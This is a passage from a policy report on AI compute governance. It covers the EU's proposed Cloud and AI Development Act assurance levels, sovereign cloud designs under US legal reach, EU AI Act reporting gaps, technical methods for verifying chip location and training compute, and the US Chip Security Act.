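The Commission has split the EUCS dispute between two laws. Its proposal of 20 January 2026 to replace the Cybersecurity Act keeps certification voluntary. The explanatory memorandum of the Commission's *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026) lists debates about data sovereignty among the causes of the delay to EUCS. ENISA would have 12 months from a request to deliver a draft scheme, and the Commission expects work on EUCS to resume, according to TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers*.

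The January proposal deals with foreign influence in a separate part on supply chains. The Commission could designate a country that poses serious and structural risks, and then forbid operators in critical sectors to use components from that country's suppliers in key systems. The worst violations could cost 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* gives examples of such risks, including laws that make companies report software flaws to the authorities early and a lack of effective judicial oversight. These examples describe China much better than the United States, and American ownership alone would not make a cloud company a restricted supplier. In *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026), DLA Piper expected adoption in late 2026 or, more likely, 2027.

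The second proposal, the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), covers ownership and foreign orders. It would create four "Union assurance levels" for cloud services sold to public bodies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) list the criteria.

| Level | Ownership and control | Protection from foreign law | Staff and software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU; a foreign parent is allowed | Data stays in the EU unless the customer wants otherwise; the parent's country must not demand early reports of software flaws | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards |
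| 2 | A foreign parent is allowed | Provider must prevent foreign access and disruption, and must not let its parent's control force it to apply foreign sanctions | Staff and support in the EU; source-code audits and a replacement plan for foreign software |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has recognised the country | Providers from a recognised country must meet the same conditions as at level 2 | Staff must be EU citizens |
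| 4 | No foreign control and no exceptions | Follows from the ban on foreign control | Foreign companies may not control the design or maintenance of the software |

Providers would assess themselves for level 1. For the other levels, they would pay an independent auditor, a national authority would then decide, and other member states could object.

The auditor would identify every owner with at least 5 per cent of the capital or votes, and would look for vetoes, dependence on a lender and long supply contracts that give a supplier real power. This test is looser than SecNumCloud's caps in some cases and stricter in others. A French provider that is 30 per cent owned by an American fund automatically breaks the French rule, but it might pass the EU audit if the stake gives the fund no say in strategy. A provider could fail the EU audit if it cannot make decisions without a particular software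 supplier, even if that supplier owns no shares in it. The annexes state that joint ventures between European and foreign companies can qualify, apparently for level 3.

Every public body would have to use at least a level 1 cloud service. Within a year of the law entering into force, member states would have to identify public activities that matter for public order, in fields such as defence, justice and health, and choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each. A body using a service at the wrong level would have up to 12 months to switch. It could avoid the requirement if no suitable service existed or the cost was disproportionate. Private companies in critical sectors could make similar assessments voluntarily, although the Commission could later make them compulsory.

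Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that about 20 per cent of public-sector workloads should fall under level 2. ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, cites a Commission estimate that only about 10 per cent of public-sector uses would need the highest levels. If both figures are roughly right, about 70 per cent of public use would stay at level 1, which an American hyperscaler with a European subsidiary can probably meet without much change.

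As an exception, the Commission could let providers from a particular country apply for level 3. That country would need an EU decision that it protects personal data adequately, and it would have to open its market and public contracts to European providers. It also could not have measures that let it demand data in conflict with the EU Data Act, force a provider to disrupt its service or apply sanctions that EU law does not accept, or withhold advanced technology. The United States would find these conditions very hard to meet, given its sanctions on the International Criminal Court and its export-control order to Anthropic. Mondaq concludes that level 3 is in practice closed to an American company acting alone.

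Eurosmart, an association of the European digital security industry, wants to remove this exception. It argues that a level open to foreign-controlled providers would blur the difference between levels and weaken confidence in them (Eurosmart, 2026). The industry association CCIA, by contrast, objects that the EU Cloud and AI Development Act is discriminatory and risks severely fragmenting the market (Peters, 2026). At the top levels, a provider must show that foreign governments and supply chains cannot affect its service, and ICLE believes that no provider of major AI workloads can credibly promise this.

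A third group of critics thinks the proposal is too weak. Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expects it to "preserve the status quo", partly because it treats dependence on foreign providers as a matter of information security. The Commission hopes that European providers will have 30 per cent of the market by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. With most public bodies at level 1, Irion's prediction seems more plausible.

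The act was not yet law on 18 November 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), so the Parliament and the member states may still change the levels considerably.

### Four designs for a sovereign cloud

Suppose the German software company with 2,000 H100s in AWS's Frankfurt region, whose parent company, US officials suspect, is in Shanghai, considers moving its training to a sovereign cloud. The table shows the four kinds it could choose from and what a US order could still achieve with each, if the provider has built the service as promised.

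| Design and example | Obtain data? | Observe workloads? | Stop the service? | Block chips and updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company that keeps data in the EU (Microsoft's EU Data Boundary) | Yes | Yes, with a legal basis beyond the CLOUD Act | Yes, at once | Yes |
| US company with a separate EU subsidiary and staff (AWS European Sovereign Cloud) | Uncertain; depends on the parent's control | Only if the EU staff cooperate or the parent alters the software | Perhaps; EU staff might keep it running for a while | Yes |
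| European operator with licensed US software (S3NS) | Not through the American licensor | Not through the American licensor | Only gradually, as the software ages | Yes |
| Fully European provider (Scaleway) | Only if it has enough business in the United States | Only if it accepts this as a licence condition | Not directly, though sanctions might frighten it | Chips yes; updates only for any US software |

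Storing data in Europe gives little protection against a US CLOUD Act order if engineers in Seattle can open the files. The European Commission dismisses the "tailored versions" that providers have launched in response to European concerns, because customers remain exposed to foreign law and the risk of disruption. These versions still have some value, since the Data Act protects data held in the EU and the provider has better grounds for contesting an order.

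AWS went further in January 2026, when it opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg. German subsidiaries with their own managers run it, and its staff live in the EU and have a copy of the source code in case the connection to America fails. A US court seeking training logs from one of these subsidiaries would have to decide whether Amazon controls the logs. Amazon owns the subsidiary and can replace its managers, which suggests that it does. But the managers must obey German law, and the engineers with the passwords could refuse an unlawful instruction.

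A shutdown order would raise similar doubts. Most US sanctions bind American companies but not their separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries, although the parent is barred from helping the subsidiary with a forbidden transaction. If Amazon had to withdraw its help, the staff in Brandenburg could probably keep the German company's job running for weeks, but maintaining such a large system for years would be much harder.

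An American court can order Google to produce data held by S3NS, but Google has no access to it. Google writes the software updates and S3NS inspects them before installation, so a hidden channel for data would have to get past S3NS's engineers. The weak point is that S3NS depends on Google for software. If the United States barred Google from sending updates, S3NS could keep running at first, and a training run of a few months could finish before it had to find a replacement.

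European ownership alone does not guarantee immunity either. In September 2025 a court in Ontario upheld an order requiring OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canadian police customer records stored in Europe and elsewhere. French law forbids the company from handing over such records outside official channels, so it faced the same conflict between laws as an American provider. At levels 2 to 4, CADA would require European providers to separate their foreign subsidiaries from the service, and auditors would check that these subsidiaries had no access to customers' data or authority over the European staff.

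None of the four designs removes dependence on American chips. CADA's assurance criteria cover software but not hardware. A separate rule would make public buyers of innovative cloud services give some credit for European hardware, but this credit may not decide the contract. Scaleway would still need Nvidia's chips, which remain subject to the US remote access rule. The German company's 2,000 H100s exceed that rule's threshold. If the company's parent is in Shanghai, Scaleway's supplier may need a licence, and Scaleway might need one for chips it already has.

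CADA would not forbid Scaleway from complying. The criterion about foreign sanctions applies only to providers under foreign control, so a French-owned provider could refuse to serve the German company to stay on good terms with BIS and still keep its place at level 4.

From level 2 upward, a provider must block remote features that could disrupt a device. If the United States required AI chips to include a remote off-switch, a European provider might have to disable it to keep its level. This would depend on whether the switch counted as part of the chip's built-in software or as hardware, which is out of scope.

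### What EU law asks of compute providers

If the United States can no longer enforce its rules on a European cloud, European rules would have to take their place, and these currently require very little of companies that rent out chips. The AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model, by which it means the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market, not the cloud provider. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a tenth of the threshold in the Biden order and about three times what DeepSeek-V3 needed.

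The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The training total includes computation used to generate synthetic data, which partly settles how to count the answers a model writes during its own training. The developer can argue that its model is harmless even though it crossed the threshold.

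At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million H100-hours. The German company's 2,000 chips would take 146 days. AWS's billing records would show all of those hours, but the AI Act does not require AWS to report them to anyone. The Commission's powers to demand documents and to examine a model are directed at the developer. If the developer does not report the run, the Commission has to learn of it in some other way.

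The place of training does not matter either. If the company trained its model in Frankfurt and released it only in China, the duties for general-purpose models would probably not apply, because nobody would have put the model on the EU market. A cloud company in Europe could therefore host a very large training run that fell outside the EU's AI law.

Other EU laws apply to cloud companies directly but for different purposes. Under the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, they must manage security risks and give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. This covers an attack on the cloud, not a customer's ordinary use of it. Data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use every year. The German company's 250 servers would draw about 2.1 megawatts, so their building would exceed that threshold, but an annual total for a building cannot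 show which customer trained which model. From January 2027 the Data Act will also forbid providers to charge customers for switching, which will make it cheaper to leave an American cloud, but also to leave a European provider that asks customers unwelcome questions.

EU law comes closest to controlling the rental of compute in its sanctions on Russia. Since late 2025, these have barred European companies from supplying certain AI and high-performance computing services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. Providers must know enough about their customers to comply, but the ban depends on who the customer is and does not require providers to report large training runs.

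CADA would not change this. It would have the Commission monitor how much compute the EU has and needs, but it contains no duty to verify who owns AI customers or to report what they train.

### Enforcement on a cloud closed to foreign orders

Measures that protect a customer from American surveillance also protect it from American enforcement of rules on AI. At levels 2 and 3, a foreign-controlled provider would have to be "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with foreign requests to provide customers' data or disrupt the service. The technical barrier works the same way whether the request is abusive or meant to stop a dangerous training run.

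CADA's definition of customer data includes telemetry and metadata, such as records of who used the service and when. Even at level 1, this data must stay in the EU unless the customer (in CADA, a public body) wants otherwise. A provider could therefore lose its recognition if it sent a ministry's detailed usage logs to BIS to meet a condition of a chip licence.

For now the loss to the United States would be small, because ministries and courts are unlikely to train frontier models for a company in China. The loss would grow if providers sold the same protected service to private AI developers. Most would buy it to protect trade secrets, but it would also attract developers that wanted to hide a large training run from the United States, and the provider could not easily tell which customers those were.

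A sovereign cloud is still fully subject to orders from European authorities. The criteria exempt sanctions that are legitimate under EU or national law, and a court in Paris can order a French provider to close an account without any conflict of laws. European authorities also have power over American companies' data centres in Europe, and Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy's services after sanctions by the EU, not the United States. But Europe lacks the information to use this power against a secret training run, because only the developer has to report one.

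A company that runs 800 H100s for a year uses about 7 million chip-hours, enough for 10²⁵ operations. The EU could require cloud providers to identify any customer that uses this much and to report the total to the Commission, which could compare it with the developers' notifications. This would be fairly easy, because very few customers are that large and providers already have the figures. The Commission could add up the reports on a customer that divided its work among several providers, but it would still have to ask what the customer had trained.

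European enforcement would not simply replace American enforcement, because the US remote access rule restricts customers based on their parent company's nationality, while the AI Act regulates the risks of models. If the German company notified the Commission of its model and met the safety duties, it would be obeying European AI law even if its parent was in Shanghai. The United States would then have to persuade a European government to act against a company that had broken no European rule, or fall back on withholding chips.

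## Verifying compute use without trusting the provider

If AWS reports that none of its customers in Frankfurt is training a model above an agreed size, the US government has some reason to believe the report, because it can punish AWS for lying. Officials in Beijing or Brussels have less reason, because AWS must obey American orders, some of them secret, and could apply the limit strictly to foreign developers and leniently to American ones without outsiders noticing. The United States has the same problem with data centres it does not control. American inspectors cannot, for example, visit a Chinese cloud company's clusters in Shanghai to check its report that they stay below the limit.

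Technical verification is meant to give both sides evidence they can check themselves, such as a signed statement from a chip, the time a signal takes to reach the chip, or part of a training run that an inspector recomputes. These methods still require trust in something other than the cloud provider, often the chip maker's cryptographic keys. For most of the chips in question, the chip maker is Nvidia.

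### What a chip can sign

Attestation depends on a pair of keys. The chip keeps a private key and uses it to sign statements. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. The manufacturer installs the private key during production and issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. It signs the certificate with its own master key, called the root of trust.

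A check has four steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, so that the operator cannot replay an old answer.
2. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number together.
4. The verifier checks the signature and the certificate, and compares the hash with those of approved firmware versions.

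Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service uses a small program on each server, rather than a separate device, to collect the signed measurements and send them to Nvidia's verification service, which returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, the checks run daily or on demand. The program is open source and cannot change the server's settings. Attestation through the service works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The 1,000 H100s near Johor Bahru belong to an older generation, so the service could monitor their health but not attest them. The H100 does support attestation through other Nvidia software.

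Passing an attestation check shows that a chip is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not who rents the chip or what it is training. With confidential computing, the chip's signed statement can also cover the customer's software, so a verifier could confirm which training program is running. This is useful only if somebody has read the program and found that it does what the customer claims.

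### Measuring location by signal delay

A chip that can sign a reply can also help to prove where it is. A landmark server, whose position the verifier knows, sends the chip a random number and measures how long the signed answer takes to come back. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 km in a vacuum. A round trip of 1 millisecond allows at most half a millisecond each way, so the chip is within 100 km of the landmark if the signal went by fibre, and within 150 km however it travelled. Each landmark's measurement places the chip inside a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

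Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from one of the H100s near Johor Bahru in 4 milliseconds. The chip must be within 600 km of the landmark, because the signal cannot travel faster than light in a vacuum. A reply from the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 13 milliseconds. The measurement thus rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland, but it cannot show whether the chip is in Malaysia or across the strait in Singapore.

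An operator can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive faster than light. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one may mean that the chip has been smuggled or that the connection is poor. Internet traffic often takes detours. IAPS's 2024 report *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the example of data that travelled 11,050 km between Moscow and New York, which are about 7,500 km apart.

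The verifier also has to choose which signal speed to assume. The fibre figure gives a tighter circle, but an operator with an unusually fast link might exceed that speed. No operator can exceed the vacuum figure, but IAPS found in trials with real landmark delays that honest chips might fail this stricter test more than half the time. Placing landmarks closer to data centres would help. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but its signals are weak inside data halls, and researchers have faked them with equipment costing about $200.

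Small-scale tests of the delay method have been encouraging. In a trial described in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), the measured delays ruled out 9 of 11 false data-centre locations and were consistent with the true one. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on H100s. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory checks, puts it at about 50 miles.

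IAPS estimated that a software-only location verification system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy.

Nvidia has already built location-verification software. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described it as optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers", meaning foreign companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, to use its Fleet Intelligence service so that they could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The service covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs at the time. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia did not give a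 start date, list the chips covered or say what would happen to a company that refused.

The requirement would apply to the Singapore company but not to AWS, even if both had chips in the same building. It would also miss the rentals that concern BIS most. If the Shanghai group's subsidiary uses 1,000 H100s in Johor Bahru, location checks will correctly place every chip in or near Malaysia. Such checks could help test the suspicion that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but not the suspicion that it rented them to Chinese companies.

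A chip in a warehouse or a shipping container does not reply to a delay check. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) therefore recommends using delay checks for initial detection and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Inspectors can be fooled too. US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro replaced smuggled servers with non-working copies carrying the right labels and serial numbers. A copy without a working chip could not have signed a reply to a delay check, so each method can catch some of what the other misses. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking operators at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips.

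### Re-computing part of a training run

Attestation and location checks reveal little about what a chip has computed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way for inspectors to find this out afterwards. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.

During training, the chip's firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights that an inspector could retrieve later. The developer would keep records of the run, including the training data, the settings and regular checkpoints. An inspector would choose some chips, retrieve their snapshots and ask the developer which run each came from. To test the answer, the inspector would start from one recorded checkpoint, repeat the training steps on the recorded data and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint.

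The inspector does not have to check everything. If a fraction *f* of the items is suspect and the inspector examines *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a secret run occupies 10 per cent of a data centre's chips, and each of those chips holds a snapshot that would reveal it, examining 44 chips gives a 99 per cent chance of finding the run. This is true whether the data centre has 10,000 chips or 100,000. The formula also applies to the stretches of a run between checkpoints. If a developer has falsified 5 per cent of them, repeating 60 gives a 95 per cent chance of catching the falsification.

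The cost depends on how long each stretch is. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours at the utilisation assumed earlier. If the run is divided into 1,000 stretches, repeating 60 of them takes 4.2 million chip-hours, or $8.4 million at $2 an hour. With 10,000 stretches, repeating 60 costs a tenth as much, but the developer has to store ten times as many checkpoints. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, with full checkpoints of about 6.7 terabytes, 10,000 checkpoints take up about 67 petabytes.

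Sampling detects large violations more reliably than small ones. If only one of 10,000 stretches of computation is falsified, an inspector who repeats 60 of them has a 0.6 per cent chance of finding it. This matters little for a rule about total computation, but a lot for a ban on a small, dangerous set of training data.

Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult. Chips round their results, and when thousands of them add numbers in a slightly different order, the rounding changes and the differences can grow. The inspector must either tolerate small mismatches, which makes some cheating possible, or have the developer train in a repeatable way that may be slower. The inspector also needs the developer's data and weights, which are trade secrets. To protect them, both sides could agree on a sealed cluster that repeats the work and reports only whether the checkpoints match.

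Shavit's proposal also requires governments to track the supply of chips, because nobody can collect snapshots from chips they do not know about. No government runs such a scheme for AI training, and there is no firm estimate of when one could start.

### Sealed supervisors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let hardware enforce a limit as well as record what happened. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the idea in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research.

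One design puts a second, trusted processor beside the AI chip and seals both in an enclosure that detects tampering. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this processor monitors every instruction and data transfer. It could count the chip's operations and sign the total without revealing the model or the data. It could also stop the chip at a limit until someone supplied a signed permit. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building the parts into new chips, adding them to existing chips, and making partial versions that change only firmware or software.

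FlexHEG could in principle work without an honest provider. An operator in Shanghai who owned the building, the servers and the network still couldn't exceed the limit without breaking the seal. But the enclosure has to withstand a government with physical possession of the chip and years to work on it. In one version, tampering would make the chip destroy itself, so a false alarm could cost the owner hardware worth tens of thousands of dollars.

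FlexHEG was still a concept in 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a version used only to attest location might take one to two years to develop and another year to mass-produce and fit to existing chips. A version that counted operations and enforced permits would probably take longer, because the processor would have to interpret much more of the chip's activity.

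### Several imperfect checks together

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, such as sensors that measure electricity use and network taps that record traffic between servers. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

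Redundancy helps even when each layer is weak. If each of six layers had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, and they failed independently, a violation would escape all six about 1.6 per cent of the time. The risk is higher if layers can fail together. Two devices that run the same faulty software protect no better than one, and a state that intimidates its engineers may silence all three layers that depend on people.

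The devices outside the chips are especially useful between rivals, because each side can build its own. A Chinese inspector could clip a Chinese-made sensor to an American server's power supply without having to trust Nvidia's cryptographic keys. Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements of an H200's electricity supply suggest that such sensors could work, but an agreement between states would require them on thousands of machines whose owner might want to falsify the readings.

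| Method | What the verifier checks | What the verifier must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip's signature and firmware | The manufacturer's keys and list of approved firmware | In commercial use |
| Location by delay | How quickly a signed reply arrives | The chip's key and the landmark servers | In early commercial use; about a year for wider official use, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
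| Re-computing a run | Whether the training records lead to the recorded checkpoints | The chip's snapshots and a complete list of chips | Proposed in 2023; no firm date |
| Taps and power sensors | Network traffic and electricity use | The devices, and that no traffic or power bypasses them | Laboratory tests of sensors; no firm date |
| FlexHEG | Signed totals, or compliance with a limit | The supervising processor and its seal | Concept; two to three years for location alone |

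### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon make some of this compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an early version of the text, would let an exporter use periodic on-site audits or pings from a trusted landmark server. A company headquartered in the United States could instead certify that all the chips are accounted for, provided the Commerce Secretary finds that it keeps continuous and secure control of them. If that option stays in the bill, AWS could certify its own chips in Malaysia, while the Singapore company would have to accept pings or auditors. The draft thus treats American jurisdiction over the operator as a substitute for technical proof. That makes sense for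 the US government, but it gives Malaysia no evidence about AWS.

Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026. The same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said Nvidia's staff had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm this, but it has since announced a tracking requirement of its own. That makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend for its newer chips.

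In July 2026 the bill's supporters arranged to include it and two other chip bills in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill (Senator Banks's office, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Beijing objected at once (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed to join the final defence package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The package was not yet law on 4 December. Another bill in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, also covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres.

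### Off-switches and suspected backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoors (hidden ways into a system) in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips and claims by American experts that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. It did not publish technical proof of a backdoor.

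Nvidia denied the allegation. In a statement the following week it promised "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." It also opposed any law that would require a remote off-switch, arguing that attackers could find and use it and that it would destroy trust in American technology. This is a good argument, because one flaw in such a switch could let a hostile state stop chips in hospitals, banks and power companies worldwide, including in the United States.

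The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes a clause in the Chip Security Act under which the bill cannot be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip that answers a ping gives its owner evidence of its location, but does not give the sender control over the chip.

But a foreign buyer cannot be sure that the chip will always work this way. Nvidia can sign new firmware, and a later version could stop the chip from working in certain countries. A 2024 IAPS report suggested that regulators could combine location checks with "region locking", disabling a chip whose location they could not verify. China's suspicion about the H20 may have been unfounded, but its worry that tracking could lead to control had some basis in American policy research. A clause in a US law offers limited reassurance, because Congress can repeal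 it.

### Who holds the keys

Nvidia controls most of what a verifier needs. It certifies each chip's identity, signs its firmware and publishes the list of approved versions. It also runs the verification service that Fleet Intelligence uses.

Using another company's verifier solves only part of the problem. Intel offers a service that can check an Nvidia GPU's evidence with locally installed software, but it still gets the approved firmware values and certificate status from Nvidia. If the United States barred Nvidia from supplying these to a country, genuine chips there could start to fail the check.

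The US government could also try to compel Nvidia to sign something. A partial precedent dates from 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign special software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI withdrew after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled the limits of this power. A foreign government cannot rule out a similar order to Nvidia, perhaps a secret one.

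A scheme whose keys all belong to one US company therefore does not solve the jurisdiction problem. It can give the United States better evidence about a data centre in Malaysia, since American officials trust Nvidia's keys more than the operator's word. But China or the EU would mostly have to trust Nvidia instead of an American cloud provider.

Fleet Intelligence may even extend American reach into sovereign clouds. It sends Nvidia continuous readings of utilisation, power, temperature and network activity, and the experiments described earlier used similar readings to recognise training. If Nvidia counts a European company such as Scaleway as a neocloud, the requirement could give an American company information about workloads in a cloud that Europeans chose in order to avoid American access. Nvidia says it requires the tool to combat smuggling and has not announced any plan to look for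 training runs, but a US authority can ask for the readings once Nvidia has them.

Shared keys could reduce this dependence. With a threshold signature, several parties hold parts of a key and a minimum number must cooperate to sign. If the United States, China, the EU and an international body each held a part, and chips accepted new firmware only when three of the four approved, no government could add an off-switch alone. But any two could block an update, including an urgent security repair, so the parties would need an emergency procedure that did not let them bypass the three-party rule.

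A simpler measure would be a public log of every firmware version that Nvidia signs, and chips that reject any version not in it. Nvidia could still sign a harmful update, but it could not do so secretly for one customer. Governments could also keep their own copies of the certificates and approved values, so that a chip's status would not depend on a server in California.

These measures still depend on the chip containing only what its maker claims. Inspectors could take some chips apart and compare them with the published design, but they might miss a small addition because modern chips are so complex. The FlexHEG version in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* relies instead on a separate processor that both sides trust. Each government could also supply its own processor and accept a result only if the two processors agreed, but this would require more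 hardware and cause more false alarms.

Another approach identifies a chip without the manufacturer's keys. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip behave slightly differently, and a verifier can use this behavior as a fingerprint. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* combines such a fingerprint with delay measurements, and *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) explores the same combination. A verifier would need to record the fingerprint while it knew which chip it was testing, and allow for changes as the chip aged. These methods are new, but they are among the few that a state could use without Nvidia's cooperation.

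### Proving a total without revealing the customer

Cloud providers would still be useful under any of these schemes because they know which account used which chips. Chip signatures could make their figures believable to people who do not trust the providers.

A developer could split a run of 10²⁶ operations among four providers, using 17.5 million H100-hours at each. A regulator would want to know the total, but the providers would not want to reveal their individual sales, nor the developer its plans.

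A cryptographic commitment can solve this. Each provider publishes a number that fixes the customer's chip-hours, *x*, without revealing them:

C = gˣ × hʳ

Here *g* and *h* are public numbers in a suitable mathematical system, and *r* is a random secret that hides *x*. The provider cannot later claim that C stood for a different total. If the regulator multiplies the four commitments, their exponents add, so the product is a commitment to the customer's combined chip-hours. The providers give the customer their four secrets, and the customer reveals only the sum of the hours and the sum of the secrets. The regulator can then check that 70 million is the right total without learning how it was divided among the providers.

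A zero-knowledge range proof would let the customer show that its total was below a limit without revealing the total. A company in Munich, for example, could prove that it had used fewer than 7 million H100-hours, roughly the amount needed to reach the EU AI Act's threshold. A provider could similarly prove location by showing that 1,000 different genuine chips had responded to a landmark within 4 milliseconds, without publishing their serial numbers or the names of the customers using them.

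The mathematics guarantees only that the parties cannot change the figures afterwards. A provider could still commit to a false figure, so somebody has to compare a sample of its records with invoices, electricity bills or signed counts from the chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of the capacity that cloud companies supply to each customer. They rate these audits as moderately effective and relatively intrusive, and think the audits could begin within about a year. Auditors also need a complete list of chips, because a total based on declared chips leaves out any undeclared ones.

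Such proofs would also ease the conflict with European law, because the detailed logs and the engineers' names could stay in the EU. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, even a signed total for a public body might count as customer data, so the act would need an exception.

The regulator can add up a customer's hours only if all four providers identify that customer in the same way. A developer that rents through four unrelated shell companies would have four separate totals, each below the limit and each supported by a valid proof.

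## How much of the world's AI compute US authority reaches

The United States has direct authority over roughly four-fifths of the world's advanced AI compute, because the chips are on US territory or an American company runs them abroad. Its authority over perhaps another tenth comes only from supplying the chips. The last tenth is in China. These are rough estimates, because the available statistics cover who owns the chips, where they are and what customers spend on cloud services, but not which government has authority over the chips.

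### Ownership, location and cloud revenue

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8 bits by that of an H100. Google's TPUv7 chip, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s.

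Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes the chips OpenAI rents from Microsoft to Microsoft. This is the useful way to count for jurisdiction, because Microsoft can switch the machines off. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use, so an order to a few cloud companies could reach most of it. But the ownership figures leave out smuggled chips and do not show which country a chip is in.

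Customs records are a better guide to location, because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. A Taiwanese news report on the same data, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. It also puts China's share at 18 per cent by number of chips, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere.

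The Oxford mapping by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu counts cloud regions instead of chips, and covers nine public cloud providers with about 70 per cent of the world market. ITPro reports that, of the 33 countries that have regions with AI accelerators, 24 have the infrastructure to train models. The mapping shows where customers can rent compute, but it counts a region with 500 GPUs the same as one with 50,000 and leaves out developers' private clusters. The consultancy Deloitte cites the Oxford research for the claim that American and Chinese companies manage 90 per cent of all AI compute. Given the method, that figure is better understood as a share of the places where compute is for rent.

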